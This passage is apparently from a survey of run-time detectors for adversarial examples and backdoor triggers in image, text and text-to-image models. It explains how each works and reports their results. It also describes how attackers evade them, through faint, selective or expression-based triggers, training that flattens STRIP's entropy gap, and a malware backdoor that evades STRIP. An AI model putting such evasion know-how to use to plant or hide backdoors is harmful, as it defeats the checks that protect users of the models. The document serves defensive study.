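Feature squeezing measures how far the output moves, but not which category it moves towards. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) also use the direction in *The Odds are Odd*. They expect noise to push an attacked image's output back towards the image's original category, and an ordinary image's output to drift in no particular direction.

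Let y be the category the model predicts and z any other category, with logits f_y and f_z. The log-odds between them are

$$f_{y,z}(x) = f_z(x) - f_y(x)$$

which is negative as long as y is ahead. The detector adds random noise η to the image many times and averages the change in the log-odds. Some pairs of categories are easier to confuse than others, so it standardises the result using ordinary training images:

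$$\bar g_{y,z}(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[f_{y,z}(x+\eta) - f_{y,z}(x)\right] - \mu_{y,z}}{s_{y,z}}$$

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the same change for ordinary images of category y. Each pair has its own threshold, and the detector flags the image if any z exceeds its threshold.

For example, suppose a picture has logits of 5.0 for "gibbon" and 3.5 for "panda", so the log-odds of "panda" over "gibbon" are −1.5. With noise added, the log-odds average −0.6, a rise of 0.9. If the log-odds for ordinary gibbon pictures rise by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standardised value is (0.9 − 0.1) / 0.2 = 4. A threshold of 3 would flag the picture, and "panda" would be the best guess at its original category.

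"Gibbon" is still ahead on average in the noisy copies, so a detector that counts label flips could miss this image. Roth and colleagues found this pattern in practice. As they added noise to an adversarial image, the original category's probability rose faster than any other category's except the predicted one's, but it generally did not become the highest.

The test assumes that the logits curve differently around attacked images than around clean ones. Curvature is necessary because linear changes in the logits average out under symmetric noise. This assumption differs from the idea that adversarial images lie close to a decision boundary.

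Roth and colleagues also found that, on CIFAR-10, ordinary images lay 0.27 units from the nearest boundary on average and adversarial images 0.37. They concluded that closeness to a boundary could not explain why their test worked, and proposed instead that an adversarial image sits in a narrow cone surrounded by its original category.

*On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) bases another detector on nearly the opposite assumption, that networks behave almost linearly around adversarial images but not around ordinary ones. Both papers report that their detectors clearly separate the two kinds of image. Both assumptions may hold, but at different distances from the image, or one may be wrong even though its detector works.

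The main experiment used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the change to each colour value within a fixed limit. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 (8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image), the log-odds test detected between 93.8% and 99.1% of attacked images across three networks. False alarm rates ranged from 0.2% to 1.4%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 2/255, the test detected at least 99.6% of attacked images on each of five networks.

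Against a Carlini-Wagner attack, the detection rate fell to 91.6% and false alarms rose to 4.8%. Feature squeezing, by contrast, does best on attacks that make the smallest changes. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a modified PGD attack later exposed flaws in the log-odds test.

### How much noise to add

The same year, Huang, Wang and Wang, in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*, built a noise test that needs only the model's probabilities. It measures the relative drop in confidence between the original image and a noisy copy. If the model gives its chosen category a probability of 0.90 for the original and 0.63 for the copy, the drop is 0.27 / 0.90, or 30%.

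They repeat this for many noisy copies and summarise the drops by 17 percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. Percentiles show whether a few copies changed drastically or all changed slightly, which an average would hide. A standard classifier trained on ordinary and attacked images then uses the percentiles to decide whether an image was attacked.

They also derive a rule for choosing the noise level σ. An attacked image cannot be farther from the boundary than the length of the attack, because undoing the attack would bring it back across. If the boundary is flat and at distance r, a noisy copy crosses it with probability Φ(−r/σ), as in the linear example above. The rule requires this probability to be at least 1 in m, which gives a chance of at least about 63% that one or more of m copies will cross.

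With 50 copies, noise of standard deviation σ can expose attacks up to about 2.05σ long, because Φ(−2.05) is about 1/50. Their DeepFool attacks on CIFAR-10, which search for the shortest path across a boundary, were 0.31 long. By this rule, exposing them takes a σ of at least 0.15, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. That is a lot of noise for a small photograph, and it may also change the labels of ordinary images.

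Huang and colleagues therefore suggest also retraining the classifier on noisy images. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this raised the detection rate for Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10 from 77.1% to 98.7%. But retraining changes the model, and one of the main advantages of perturbation-based detection is not having to do that.

Without retraining, the detector had an AUROC of 0.928 against BIM on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.897 for feature squeezing. On ImageNet, the figures were 0.919 and 0.461. The comparison gives the newer method an advantage, because its final classifier had trained on examples of the attack it had to detect, while feature squeezing sets its threshold without seeing any attack. With the retrained model, when Huang and colleagues trained the classifier on BIM and tested it on Carlini-Wagner images, detection fell only from 98.7% to 95%.

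### Attacking the input again

Random noise rarely moves an image in a direction that changes its label (see the previous section). A defender who knows the model's gradients can instead use them to attack the incoming image and measure how hard it is to change the label.

In 2021, Zhao, Chen and colleagues proposed a detector called A2D in *Attack as Defense*. It measures this effort by running an iterative attack on the input and counting the iterations until the label changes. They count iterations because running time varies with the hardware, and they rule out FGSM because it takes only one step.

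The detector then compares the count with those of known images, either by finding the most similar examples or by computing a Z-score, the number of standard deviations from the average. If ordinary images change label after 40 iterations on average, with a standard deviation of 10, an input that changes label after 5 has a Z-score of −3.5, and the detector flags it.

A2D assumes that adversarial images are easier to attack than ordinary ones. Zhao and colleagues argue that training moves the decision boundary away from ordinary images by repeatedly reducing the model's error on them, and that attackers tend to stop just past the boundary because they look for small changes.

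They checked this with CLEVER, a method that estimates the smallest change needed to alter an image's label. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, the average score was 0.385 before any attack, 0.033 after BIM and 0.0005 after Carlini-Wagner. After FGSM it was 0.274, and the confidence interval overlapped with that for ordinary images. The assumption is therefore well supported for attacks that minimise the change, but only weakly for attacks that take a single large step. CLEVER took about 1,150 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card, so they use the effort needed to attack an image as a substitute.

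These measurements conflict with those of Roth and colleagues, who found adversarial images slightly farther from the boundary than ordinary ones. The two groups used different networks, attack settings and ways of estimating distance, so neither result refutes the other. Before using A2D, it is worth checking that adversarial images are easier to attack than ordinary ones on the model in question.

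In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019), Hu and colleagues had already used repeated attacks, but they treated the opposite result as suspicious. Their detector has two criteria, and an input must pass both:

- Random noise should barely change the model's output, because an ordinary image is stable under noise.
- A gradient-based attack should change the label within a few steps, because an ordinary image nearly always has an adversarial neighbour close by.

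The first criterion catches images that are just past a boundary. An attacker can avoid it by pushing the image deeper into the wrong region, but a new attack then needs more steps to move the image out. The second criterion catches images that need unusually many steps. Ordinary images are easy to attack, which is normally a weakness of neural networks, but the detector uses this as evidence that an image is genuine.

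The flat-boundary example shows how the criteria combine. Suppose ordinary images lie 1 unit from the boundary, the noise has σ = 0.25, and each attack step covers 0.1 units. An ordinary image keeps its label under the noise and changes label after about 10 attack steps. An adversarial image 0.1 units past the boundary fails the noise test, and one 3 units past it fails the attack test because it needs about 30 steps to change label. An adversarial image 1 unit past the boundary passes both tests because it is as far from the boundary as an ordinary image.

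The two-sided test therefore assumes that real attackers have difficulty placing an image in that middle range. A2D would also pass the image at 1 unit, and it would pass the one at 3 units, because it flags only images that are easy to attack.

Attacking an adversarial image again can also help recover its original label. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) take an image flagged by a separate detector, attack it until its label changes, and use the new label as their estimate of the original. If the first attack moved the image across only one decision boundary, the smallest change that alters the label usually restores the original one. They tested the method on image and speech recognition with up to seven attacks. They expect the hardest cases to be images far from the boundary and images that an attacker has moved into a category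 the model originally considered unlikely.

### Comparing two classifiers

The sensitivity-inconsistency detector (SID) of Tian and colleagues (2021) changes the decision boundary as well as the input. It uses a second classifier that processes the image through a wavelet transform, which separates coarse structure from fine detail. The second classifier's boundary differs from the first's, especially where the first's curves sharply. SID measures how much the two classifiers' outputs disagree for the same image, and a small trained network classifies the disagreement as suspicious or not.

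SID assumes that an attacker has fitted the image to one classifier's boundary. An ordinary image lies well inside its region, so a moderate shift of the boundary doesn't change its label. An adversarial image that depends on a sharp bend in the first classifier's boundary may fall on the other side of the second classifier's boundary. The assumption fails when an adversarial image fools both classifiers in the same way, which can happen because adversarial images made for one network often fool others.

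SID needs to run each of its two classifiers only once per image, whereas a noise test may need to run one classifier 50 times. However, the defender has to train SID's second classifier beforehand.

### Comparing scores on the same attack

These papers used different networks, attacks and false-alarm rates, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods. In October 2026, Kalita and Singh compared several simpler scores under the same conditions. They attacked 14 publicly released CIFAR-10 networks with 10-step PGD, using 500 images per run and three random seeds for each network. The attack used no information about the detector.

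They tested three budgets. The AUROC for separating ordinary images from attacked ones was:

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the original image | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Consistency under noise alone | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Share of six altered copies that keep the label | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Consistency under all six operators | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
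| Movement of the internal embedding | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The previous section describes the six mild operators and the consistency score used here. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an image's internal representation is compared with the training data, and it requires no altered copies.

The figures for confidence are far below 0.5 because PGD keeps altering the image after the label has changed, which left the attacked images with higher confidence than ordinary ones. A detector that treated high confidence as suspicious would have reached 0.98 at the largest budget, but it would fail against an attack that stops as soon as the label changes. A defender who doesn't know the attack in advance can't safely choose whether to treat high or low confidence as suspicious.

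The low figures for noise have the same explanation. At 8/255, attacked images were more stable under noise than ordinary images, as one would expect with a backdoor trigger. Whether adversarial images are unstable therefore depends on the perturbation and the attack.

Consistency under all six operators detected attacks better than chance at every budget, but became less effective as the attack grew. A mild operator undoes only part of a large change, and what remains may be enough to keep the wrong label. The Mahalanobis distance detected attacks better as the budget grew, because a larger attack makes the image look less like ordinary data. Since the two scores have complementary strengths, a defender could reasonably use both.

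Kalita and Singh measured how far the embedding, the list of numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, moved under the same six operators. This score performed best at every budget, probably in part because probabilities barely change when a model is very confident. In a two-category example, a drop in the logit margin from 8 to 5 lowers the confidence only from 0.9997 to 0.9933. The label stays the same, but the embedding may have moved a long way.

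Using the embedding requires access to the model's internals. Someone who can query a classifier only through an online service has to rely on labels and probabilities, for which the best figures in the table are 0.83, 0.80 and 0.73.

### Why smoothing works where noise does not

The size of the attack and the size of the noise explain much of the gap. An attack that changes each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 2/255 moves the image about 0.0078 × √3,072, or 0.43 units. Kalita and Singh added noise with σ = 0.01, which typically moves an image only 0.01 units along any one direction, including the attack's, so it leaves the attack almost entirely intact.

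Blurring can weaken the attack directly. The blur operator takes about 62% of each new pixel's value from the old pixel and 38% from its eight neighbours. If the attack raises some values and lowers others with no relation between neighbouring pixels, the neighbours' changes tend to cancel out, and only about 62% of the attack remains. The blur then moves the image back by about 0.17 units along the attack's direction, roughly 17 times as far as the noise typically does.

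Neighbouring pixels in an ordinary photograph tend to have similar values, so averaging them changes the subject much less than it changes the attack. This is the erasure mechanism from the previous section. Real attack patterns are less random than the one in this example, and an attacker could use a smooth pattern that survives blurring.

Kalita and Singh compared noise with all six operators together, so their table doesn't show how much of the gain came from blur. Xu and colleagues' 2017 results separate the operators better. On CIFAR-10, BIM changed values by at most 0.008, the same as the smallest budget in the table above. A 2×2 median filter alone detected 55% of the BIM images, while reducing the colour depth to 5 bits detected 5%. On ImageNet, the figures were 42% and 2%.

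Rounding colours in photographs acts more like adding noise than erasing small changes. With 5 bits, the permitted values are about 0.032 apart. A change of 0.008 disappears if the old and new values round to the same level, as when 0.390 becomes 0.398. If the value crosses a rounding point, as when 0.400 becomes 0.408, the change grows to about 0.032. About a quarter of values cross, so the average change after rounding is still about 0.008.

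Handwritten digits are an exception because nearly all their pixels are close to black or white. Raising a black pixel from 0.05 to 0.35 has no effect once the image is rounded to one bit, since both values become 0. This helps explain why rounding works very well on digits and poorly on photographs.

On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, smoothing with a 2×2 median filter lowered accuracy from 94.84% to 89.29%, whereas 5-bit colour lowered it only to 94.55%. If smoothing changes an ordinary image's label, the detector may wrongly flag that image as adversarial.

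Noise can still work if the detector uses it differently. At the same 8/255 budget, Roth and colleagues detected at least 93.8% of attacked CIFAR-10 images with noise alone. They measured the direction in which the logits changed, because logits can keep changing when the probabilities no longer do. Averaging over many noisy copies revealed a small but consistent shift towards the original category. Kalita and Singh's noise score uses only label changes and the size of the change in confidence for a single noisy copy, and both are close to zero for a confidently misclassified image.

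### Removing words from a text

The same approach works for text classifiers, such as those that label a review positive or negative. An attacker typically replaces a few words with near-synonyms until the label changes. Mosca and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, remove the words one at a time and observe how the logits react. If y is the category predicted for the full text x, the reaction to removing word i is

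$$f_y(x \setminus w_i) - \max_{j \ne y} f_j(x \setminus w_i)$$

This value is the original category's lead after that word is removed. A negative value means that removing the word changes the label. A trained classifier uses the values for all the words, sorted by size, to classify the text as adversarial or not.

Suppose an attacker changes "dreadful" to "direful" in a bad review, and the model now labels it positive, with the positive score 1.2 above the negative score. Removing an ordinary word such as "plot" reduces this lead to 1.1, but removing "direful" reduces it to −0.9, which changes the label back to negative. In an unaltered positive review, several words usually support the label, so removing any one of them doesn't change it.

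The method assumes that the label of an adversarial text depends more on a few replaced words than the label of an ordinary text depends on any of its words. This can be false for short texts, since removing "not" from "not good" reverses the label even when no attacker has changed the text. The method also runs the model once per word, so longer texts take more computation.

### Recent detectors

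*Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (Long, Lin and Yang, 2024) describes a detector that repeatedly erases and restores parts of an image. In each round, it uses the model's gradients to select 3% of the image, erases it, and has a second network fill in the gaps from what remains. Ordinary images tend to stay close to the original, while adversarial ones drift away. After each round, the detector records how far both the pixels and the logits have drifted.

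Long and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.998 on MNIST, 0.978 on CIFAR-10 and 0.945 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. The best of seven earlier methods reached 0.974, 0.911 and 0.935.

They criticise earlier transformation-based detectors, including SID, for lacking theoretical support, and offer a proof that ordinary images remain stable. The proof adds a correction term that exactly cancels the disturbance, so ordinary images are stable by construction. The working detector uses the repair network instead of this term, so the evidence for the detector is experimental.

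The sliding-mask test of 2025 covers one region of the image at a time, which can show where the model's answer is fragile as well as whether it is. *AEGIS* (2026) alters the whole image. Boughdiri and colleagues compute five measures from the altered copies:

- the flip score;
- the share of copies that disagree with the most common label among the copies;
- the similarity of the network's internal features across copies, measured once in an early layer and once in a middle layer;
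- the entropy of the predictions.

The flip score and the disagreement among the copies can give opposite results. If the model labels the original "gibbon" and all ten copies "panda", the flip score is 1 but the disagreement is 0. A detector that used only the disagreement would miss this image.

The reported AUROC of 0.921 comes from a test on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, that used ordinary images and five kinds of attack. Two were FGSM and PGD. The other three placed a conspicuous patch on the image, altered its texture or context, or changed its geometry. The attackers had full access to the classifier.

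Boughdiri and colleagues also trained the first stage of their system to recognise these six categories, so the result shows how well *AEGIS* identifies kinds of attack it was trained on. It may do worse on new kinds, just as Kalita and Singh's combined score lost most of its benefit on unfamiliar corruptions.

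## Detecting backdoor triggers by blending and scaling inputs

Backdoor trigger detectors flag an input when strong perturbations don't change the model's answer. Gao and colleagues named their 2019 blending test STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation". Many later papers compare their methods with it or test attacks against it. Its successors apply much the same test but perturb something else, such as the brightness of the image, the model's parameters or the words of a text. All these tests depend on how a trigger behaves under perturbation, and attackers have found several ways to change that behaviour.

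### Overlaying other images

STRIP needs the model's output probabilities and a small set of clean images that the defender has kept aside. It doesn't need the model's parameters or an example of the trigger. For each incoming image, it follows these steps:

1. Draw N images at random from the clean set.
2. Overlay each of them on the incoming image by adding the pixel values in fixed proportions. This gives N blends.
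3. Run the model on every blend and compute the entropy of each output.
4. Average the N entropies, and flag the image if the average is at or below the threshold.

The entropy for the n-th blend and the average over all blends are

$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i, \qquad H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n$$

where M is the number of categories and y_i is the probability of category i. Entropy runs from 0 bits, when the model is certain, to log₂ M bits, when it gives every category the same probability.

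Suppose a classifier has four categories, so the maximum is 2 bits. For a blend of two ordinary pictures, it gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is

$$0.4(1.32) + 0.3(1.74) + 0.2(2.32) + 0.1(3.32) \approx 1.85 \text{ bits}$$

If one of the pictures carries a trigger, the model might give the attacker's category 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The entropy is then

$$0.97(0.044) + 3 \times 0.01(6.64) \approx 0.24 \text{ bits}$$

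If the other blends give similar outputs, a threshold of 1 bit passes the ordinary picture and flags the one with the trigger.

This score measures how uncertain the model is about each blend, not whether its predictions differ between blends. If the model assigns a probability of 0.97 to "panda" for one blend and 0.97 to "gibbon" for the next, the average entropy is still only 0.24 bits. Averaging the two sets of probabilities before computing the entropy would give 1.14 bits. An ordinary image can therefore look suspicious if the model assigns different labels to its blends, each with high confidence.

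Gao and colleagues tested STRIP with 100 blends per image, on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the results were:

| Images and trigger | Average entropy of clean images | Threshold | Triggered images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
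| MNIST, heart | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

The digits had the narrowest range in which to set a threshold. Their average entropy was about 0.2 bits out of a possible 3.32, so the model was usually confident even about two overlaid digits. Allowing 3% false alarms reduced the misses for the square trigger to 0.75%.

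These figures are a historical baseline, from tests on small networks with attackers who did not try to evade the detector. Under those conditions, STRIP detected a wide range of triggers. It caught every image with a cartoon cat spread over the whole picture, a trigger that had evaded detectors that look for small patches. With ten triggers, each assigned to a different category, it missed at most 0.1% of images for any category, at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Most of the triggered images it missed on CIFAR-10 were harmless, because the trigger had failed to produce the attacker's label.

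The test may not need a hundred blends. On the traffic signs, ten were enough to separate clean from triggered images completely. Gao and colleagues suggest increasing the number of blends, N, until the spread of entropies among clean images stops changing much. A defender can check this without any triggered examples.

### Amplifying the pixels

*SCALE-UP* (2023) multiplies every pixel value in the incoming image by a series of factors and checks whether the label changes, so it doesn't need clean images to overlay.

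If pixel values range from 0 to 1, multiplying them by 3 turns a dark pixel of 0.1 into 0.3. A pixel of 0.5 would become 1.5, so it is capped at 1. As the factor grows, nearly every pixel that isn't black reaches 1, and the picture washes out. The model usually stops giving an ordinary image its original label. A trigger made of pure black and white pixels doesn't change at all, so it can still produce the attacker's label.

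The score is the share of amplified copies that keep the original label. An ordinary image that keeps its label on one of five copies scores 0.2, and a triggered image that keeps its label on all five scores 1. A threshold of 0.5 separates them. The score uses only labels, so a customer can apply it to a model behind an online service that returns nothing else.

Multiplying pixel values barely changes some images. A scanned digit, for example, is already almost black and white, so it may keep its label even without a trigger. A defender should check the false-alarm rate on such images before relying on this method.

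### Comparing kinds of corruption

A trigger may survive one kind of perturbation but not another. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023) uses this unevenness to detect triggered inputs. Its detector, TeCo, applies several kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and compression, at increasing severity, and records the severity at which each kind first changes the label.

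An ordinary image tends to lose its label at similar severities across different kinds of corruption. A triggered image may keep the attacker's label under strong brightness changes, which leave the trigger's shape intact, but lose it under a slight blur, which smears the trigger. Suppose an ordinary image loses its label at severities 3, 3, 4 and 3 for four kinds of corruption, and a triggered image at 5, 5, 1 and 1. The standard deviations are about 0.4 and 2, so TeCo flags the triggered image.

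STRIP could miss this image if the overlay damaged the trigger as much as the blur did. A trigger that survived every corruption equally well would give a small standard deviation, so TeCo could miss it.

With thresholds estimated from clean images, TeCo judged about 90% of images correctly for convolutional networks and 86% to 90% for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. These figures are averages over five image collections. Accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10, at 78% to 81% for convolutional networks and 71% to 80% for transformers.

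### Amplifying the model's parameters

*IBD-PSC* (2024) perturbs the model instead of the image. It amplifies the parameters of selected batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network, and runs the same image through the altered versions. The model's confidence stays much the same for a triggered image but not for an ordinary one. An algorithm chooses how many layers to amplify.

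Unlike pixel values, parameters have no maximum, so the defender can amplify them well beyond the point where an image would wash out. The image also reaches the network unaltered, with the trigger intact. However, the defender needs access to the model's parameters, so they can't test a model available only through an online service. The experiments covered thirteen backdoor attacks.

### Adding a word to a text

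Because a defender can't blend or brighten a sentence, Gao and colleagues suggested replacing random words in it. Most replacements would miss the trigger, so the model would still output the attacker's label. *RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds one specially prepared word instead.

The defender chooses the category to protect, such as "not toxic" in a comment filter, then tunes a word's embedding until adding that word to clean texts reliably lowers the model's confidence in the category. A trigger keeps the confidence high, so a text is suspicious if adding the word barely lowers it.

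For example, the word might lower the model's confidence that an ordinary comment is harmless from 0.95 to 0.70, but only from 0.99 to 0.97 for a comment with a trigger. If the smallest acceptable fall is 0.10, the detector flags the second comment. This method needs one extra run of the model per text, while STRIP needs N. In experiments on sentiment and toxicity classifiers, it detected triggers better than earlier run-time defences and used much less computation.

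The prepared word differs from a random replacement because the defender has fitted it to the model. Adding it affects the model's output on clean texts without replacing any of their words.

### Scaling attention in text-to-image models

A text-to-image model produces a picture instead of a list of probabilities, so a detector can't measure entropy or check for a label change. One earlier detector, UFID, generates pictures from altered versions of a prompt and flags the prompt if the pictures stay too similar. In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested UFID on five backdoor attacks. Its AUROC was 99.9% for one attack but 13.7% for another, and averaged 45.7%. The 13.7% means that prompts with the trigger usually gave less consistent pictures than ordinary prompts, the reverse of what UFID relies on.

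Their own detector, SET, looks inside the model. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture over many steps, and at each step a mechanism called cross-attention determines how much each word of the prompt affects each part of the picture. The model computes a table of scores S, converts each row into weights that add up to 1 with a function called softmax, and uses the weights to average a set of word values V. SET multiplies the scores by a factor λ before the conversion:

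$$R^{\lambda} = \text{softmax}(\lambda S)\, V$$

A factor λ below 1 makes the weights more even, and a factor above 1 concentrates them on the highest-scoring word. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the normal weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With λ = 0.2 they become 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, and with λ = 10 the first word gets almost all the weight.

SET works as follows:

1. Run the model normally for the first five steps and record the cross-attention outputs in selected layers.
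2. Repeat the run with λ set to 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20.
3. Compute the mean squared difference between the scaled and normal outputs for each factor, step and layer, and collect the results in one list.
4. Use a small network, trained on 1,000 ordinary prompts, to turn the list into a point in space. Flag the prompt if the point lies too far from the centre of the ordinary ones.

The last step avoids having to decide in advance whether a trigger makes the output too stable or too unstable. A case with two words shows why that would be difficult. Let their scores be a and b, their weights p₁ and p₂, and their values v₁ and v₂. The output is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂, and its rate of change at λ = 1 is

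$$\frac{dR}{d\lambda} = p_1 p_2 (a-b)(v_1 - v_2)$$

If a is 1 more than b, the rate is about 0.20 times the difference between the values. If a is 6 more than b, the first word has 99.8% of the weight, and the rate falls to about 0.015 times the difference. The output is therefore more stable when a trigger word takes nearly all the attention weight, and less stable when the trigger word's value is far from those of the other words. Li and colleagues prove more generally that the average difference between triggered and ordinary prompts can be positive or negative, depending on the attack. Their proof covers only factors close to 1, much closer than those SET uses, and it assumes that the two kinds of prompt differ in sensitivity.

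SET reached an average AUROC of 95.1%, compared with 86.0% for the best earlier method. Its lowest AUROC was 83.4%, on an attack tied to a particular object, where the trigger might be "beautiful cat". On an attack that hides the trigger in the sentence structure, its AUROC was 92.9%. At its learned threshold, however, SET classified only about 65% of prompts correctly for each of these two attacks, when guessing would give 50%.

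The results also depend heavily on the settings. Training on 800 ordinary prompts instead of 1,000 lowered the average AUROC to 61.8%, and training on 1,200 lowered it to 44.5%, but with 1,500 it was 70.1%. Li and colleagues explain that too few prompts represent ordinary behaviour poorly and too many make the ordinary region too wide, but that doesn't account for the rise at 1,500. Using three steps instead of five gave 42.0%. A detector this sensitive may need retuning for each model, and a defender without examples of the attack has no obvious way to do that. The main reported AUROC is probably higher than the detector would achieve on a new model or attack.

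### How often a trigger must survive

STRIP does not need the trigger to control every blend. Suppose the trigger controls the output in a share q of the blends, which then have an entropy of 0.24 bits, and the remaining blends have the ordinary 1.85 bits. The average is

$$H = 0.24\,q + 1.85\,(1-q)$$

With a threshold of 1 bit, the detector flags the image only if q, the fraction of blends the trigger controls, is above about 0.53. A trigger that controls 95% of the blends gives an average of 0.32 bits, while one that controls 5% gives 1.77 bits, almost the same as an ordinary image.

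For q to be high, the trigger has to work on any image, because each blend contains parts of another image. It also has to stay recognisable under the overlay and outweigh the content of both images. A backdoor can be useful to an attacker without meeting all of these conditions.

### Faint triggers

If a trigger brightens its pixels by 0.2, an equal blend reduces that change to 0.1, while the overlaid picture may change the same pixels by much more. The model may then no longer respond to the trigger.

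Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*, built their own version of STRIP and tested it on triggers with strengths between 0.15 and 0.5, where 1 is full strength. They compared it with a method of their own that uses a much gentler perturbation:

| Images | Trigger strength | STRIP: detected | STRIP: false alarms | Gentler method: detected | Gentler method: false alarms |
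|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.15 | 63.40% | 32.60% | 99.63% | 9.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 96.32% | 10.43% | 99.76% | 10.18% |
| GTSRB | 0.2 | 73.95% | 11.20% | 99.91% | 1.15% |

On the clothing images, STRIP flagged 63% of triggered images and 33% of clean ones, so it was nearly useless there. Its false-alarm rates were also far above the 1% in the original tests, so the comparison doesn't show how many faint triggers it would catch at a 1% rate.

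STRIP can detect some faint triggers. When Gao and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 trigger 90% transparent, STRIP missed only 0.10% of the images containing it, at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. A network can learn a faint trigger well enough that it still works after blending. The two groups used different networks, triggers and implementations, so a defender can't infer a minimum trigger strength from their results.

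The gentler method uses a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern of small pixel changes that makes the model misclassify most images. The defender computes it once from 300 clean images, then adds it to each incoming image and flags the image if the label stays the same. Much like the prepared word in a text, the perturbation is small but fitted to the model, so it changes the label of most clean images without covering the trigger.

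A perturbation computed separately for each image works less well than a universal one. If an image carries a trigger, the trigger determines its label, so a perturbation designed to change that label will mostly alter the trigger's pixels and disable it. The image then changes label and looks clean. The universal perturbation is computed from clean images, so it mainly disturbs the features the model uses to classify ordinary images. When Xue and colleagues computed a perturbation for each image with DeepFool, the detection rate fell as low as 65%.

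Its main drawback is the false-alarm rate of 9% to 10% on two of the three collections. The method can't distinguish an ordinary image that resists the universal pattern from one with a trigger, and the basic test has no threshold to adjust because it has only two outcomes.

Faint triggers may also escape the amplification test. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) finds that the scores of 20 images are very similar with and without an invisible trigger. This small, single-class sample is enough to show that the test can fail, but not to estimate how often.

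### Triggers that work only on some inputs

Some backdoors respond to a trigger only when it appears on particular kinds of input. Gao and colleagues tested one that made a model classify images from seven CIFAR-10 categories as "horse". The trigger succeeded on 98.2% of images from those categories, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Overlaying a picture of a ship on a cat image that contains the trigger weakens the features that the backdoor needs, so the output becomes uncertain again.

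The entropies of triggered images still differed from those of clean images in this test. A defender with examples of both could have used the difference to detect triggered images, but one with only clean images could not have set a reliable threshold. Gao and colleagues list such triggers as a limitation of STRIP.

*Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a selective backdoor for malware authors, who want to protect their own programs and gain little from protecting anyone else's. The backdoored classifier labels a malicious Android app as benign only if the app contains both the trigger and the patterns typical of the attacker's own software. The same trigger has little effect in another author's malware. In tests on about 150,000 apps, including malware from 400 families, the attack evaded STRIP.

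Mixing such an app with others dilutes the author's patterns, so the backdoor no longer controls the output. Entropy can also vary less here, because the output of a two-class classifier has at most 1 bit of entropy. The attacker gives up a trigger that works for everyone, which they did not want anyway.

In face recognition, the trigger can be part of the face itself. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) used natural expressions and the filters of a photo-editing app as triggers. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, STRIP detected 30% of images in which the trigger was a slightly open mouth, 20% for arched eyebrows or narrowed eyes, and none for a natural smile. It detected none of the images with filters that changed a person's apparent age, make-up or smile.

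An expression involves the whole face and looks different on each person. Overlaying another face can leave no clear expression, whereas a black-and-white square would still be visible. But the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The filter attacks made the model mistake one particular person for another, so overlaying a third person's face may have removed the identity that the backdoor needed. The expressions were also unreliable triggers, with success rates between 30% and 90% before any blending.

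Each expression test used only ten triggered images, so a detection rate of 30% means STRIP detected three of them. The tests clearly show that STRIP can miss this kind of trigger, but they are too small for the differences between expressions to mean much.

### Attackers who plan for the test during training

An attacker who controls training can influence how the model responds to blended images as well as unblended ones. The defender has no untampered version of the model for comparison, so they can't tell what its entropies would normally be.

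Gao and colleagues tried this attack against their own detector. The trigger still worked on the manipulated model 99.95% of the time, and the model's accuracy on clean images was 86.61%, close to the ordinary backdoored model's 87.34%. The entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped, so no threshold could separate them.

However, the overlapping entropies were all above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten categories, whereas clean images had averaged 1.11 bits before. They also no longer followed a bell-shaped distribution. A defender who measures the entropies of some clean images before using the model can notice both changes and reject it. They can't identify individual triggered inputs this way, but they don't need to if they never deploy the model.

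*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) criticises this attack for the same abnormal values. It describes another way to match the entropies of clean and triggered inputs, and reports that the trigger remained effective while STRIP could not detect it. Checking the distribution for abnormal values is therefore worthwhile, but a more careful attacker might evade the check. Text classifiers face the same problem, and *Backdoor Attack against NLP models with Robustness-Aware Perturbation defense* (2022) presents an attack aimed at the prepared-word test.

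### Triggers made less reliable

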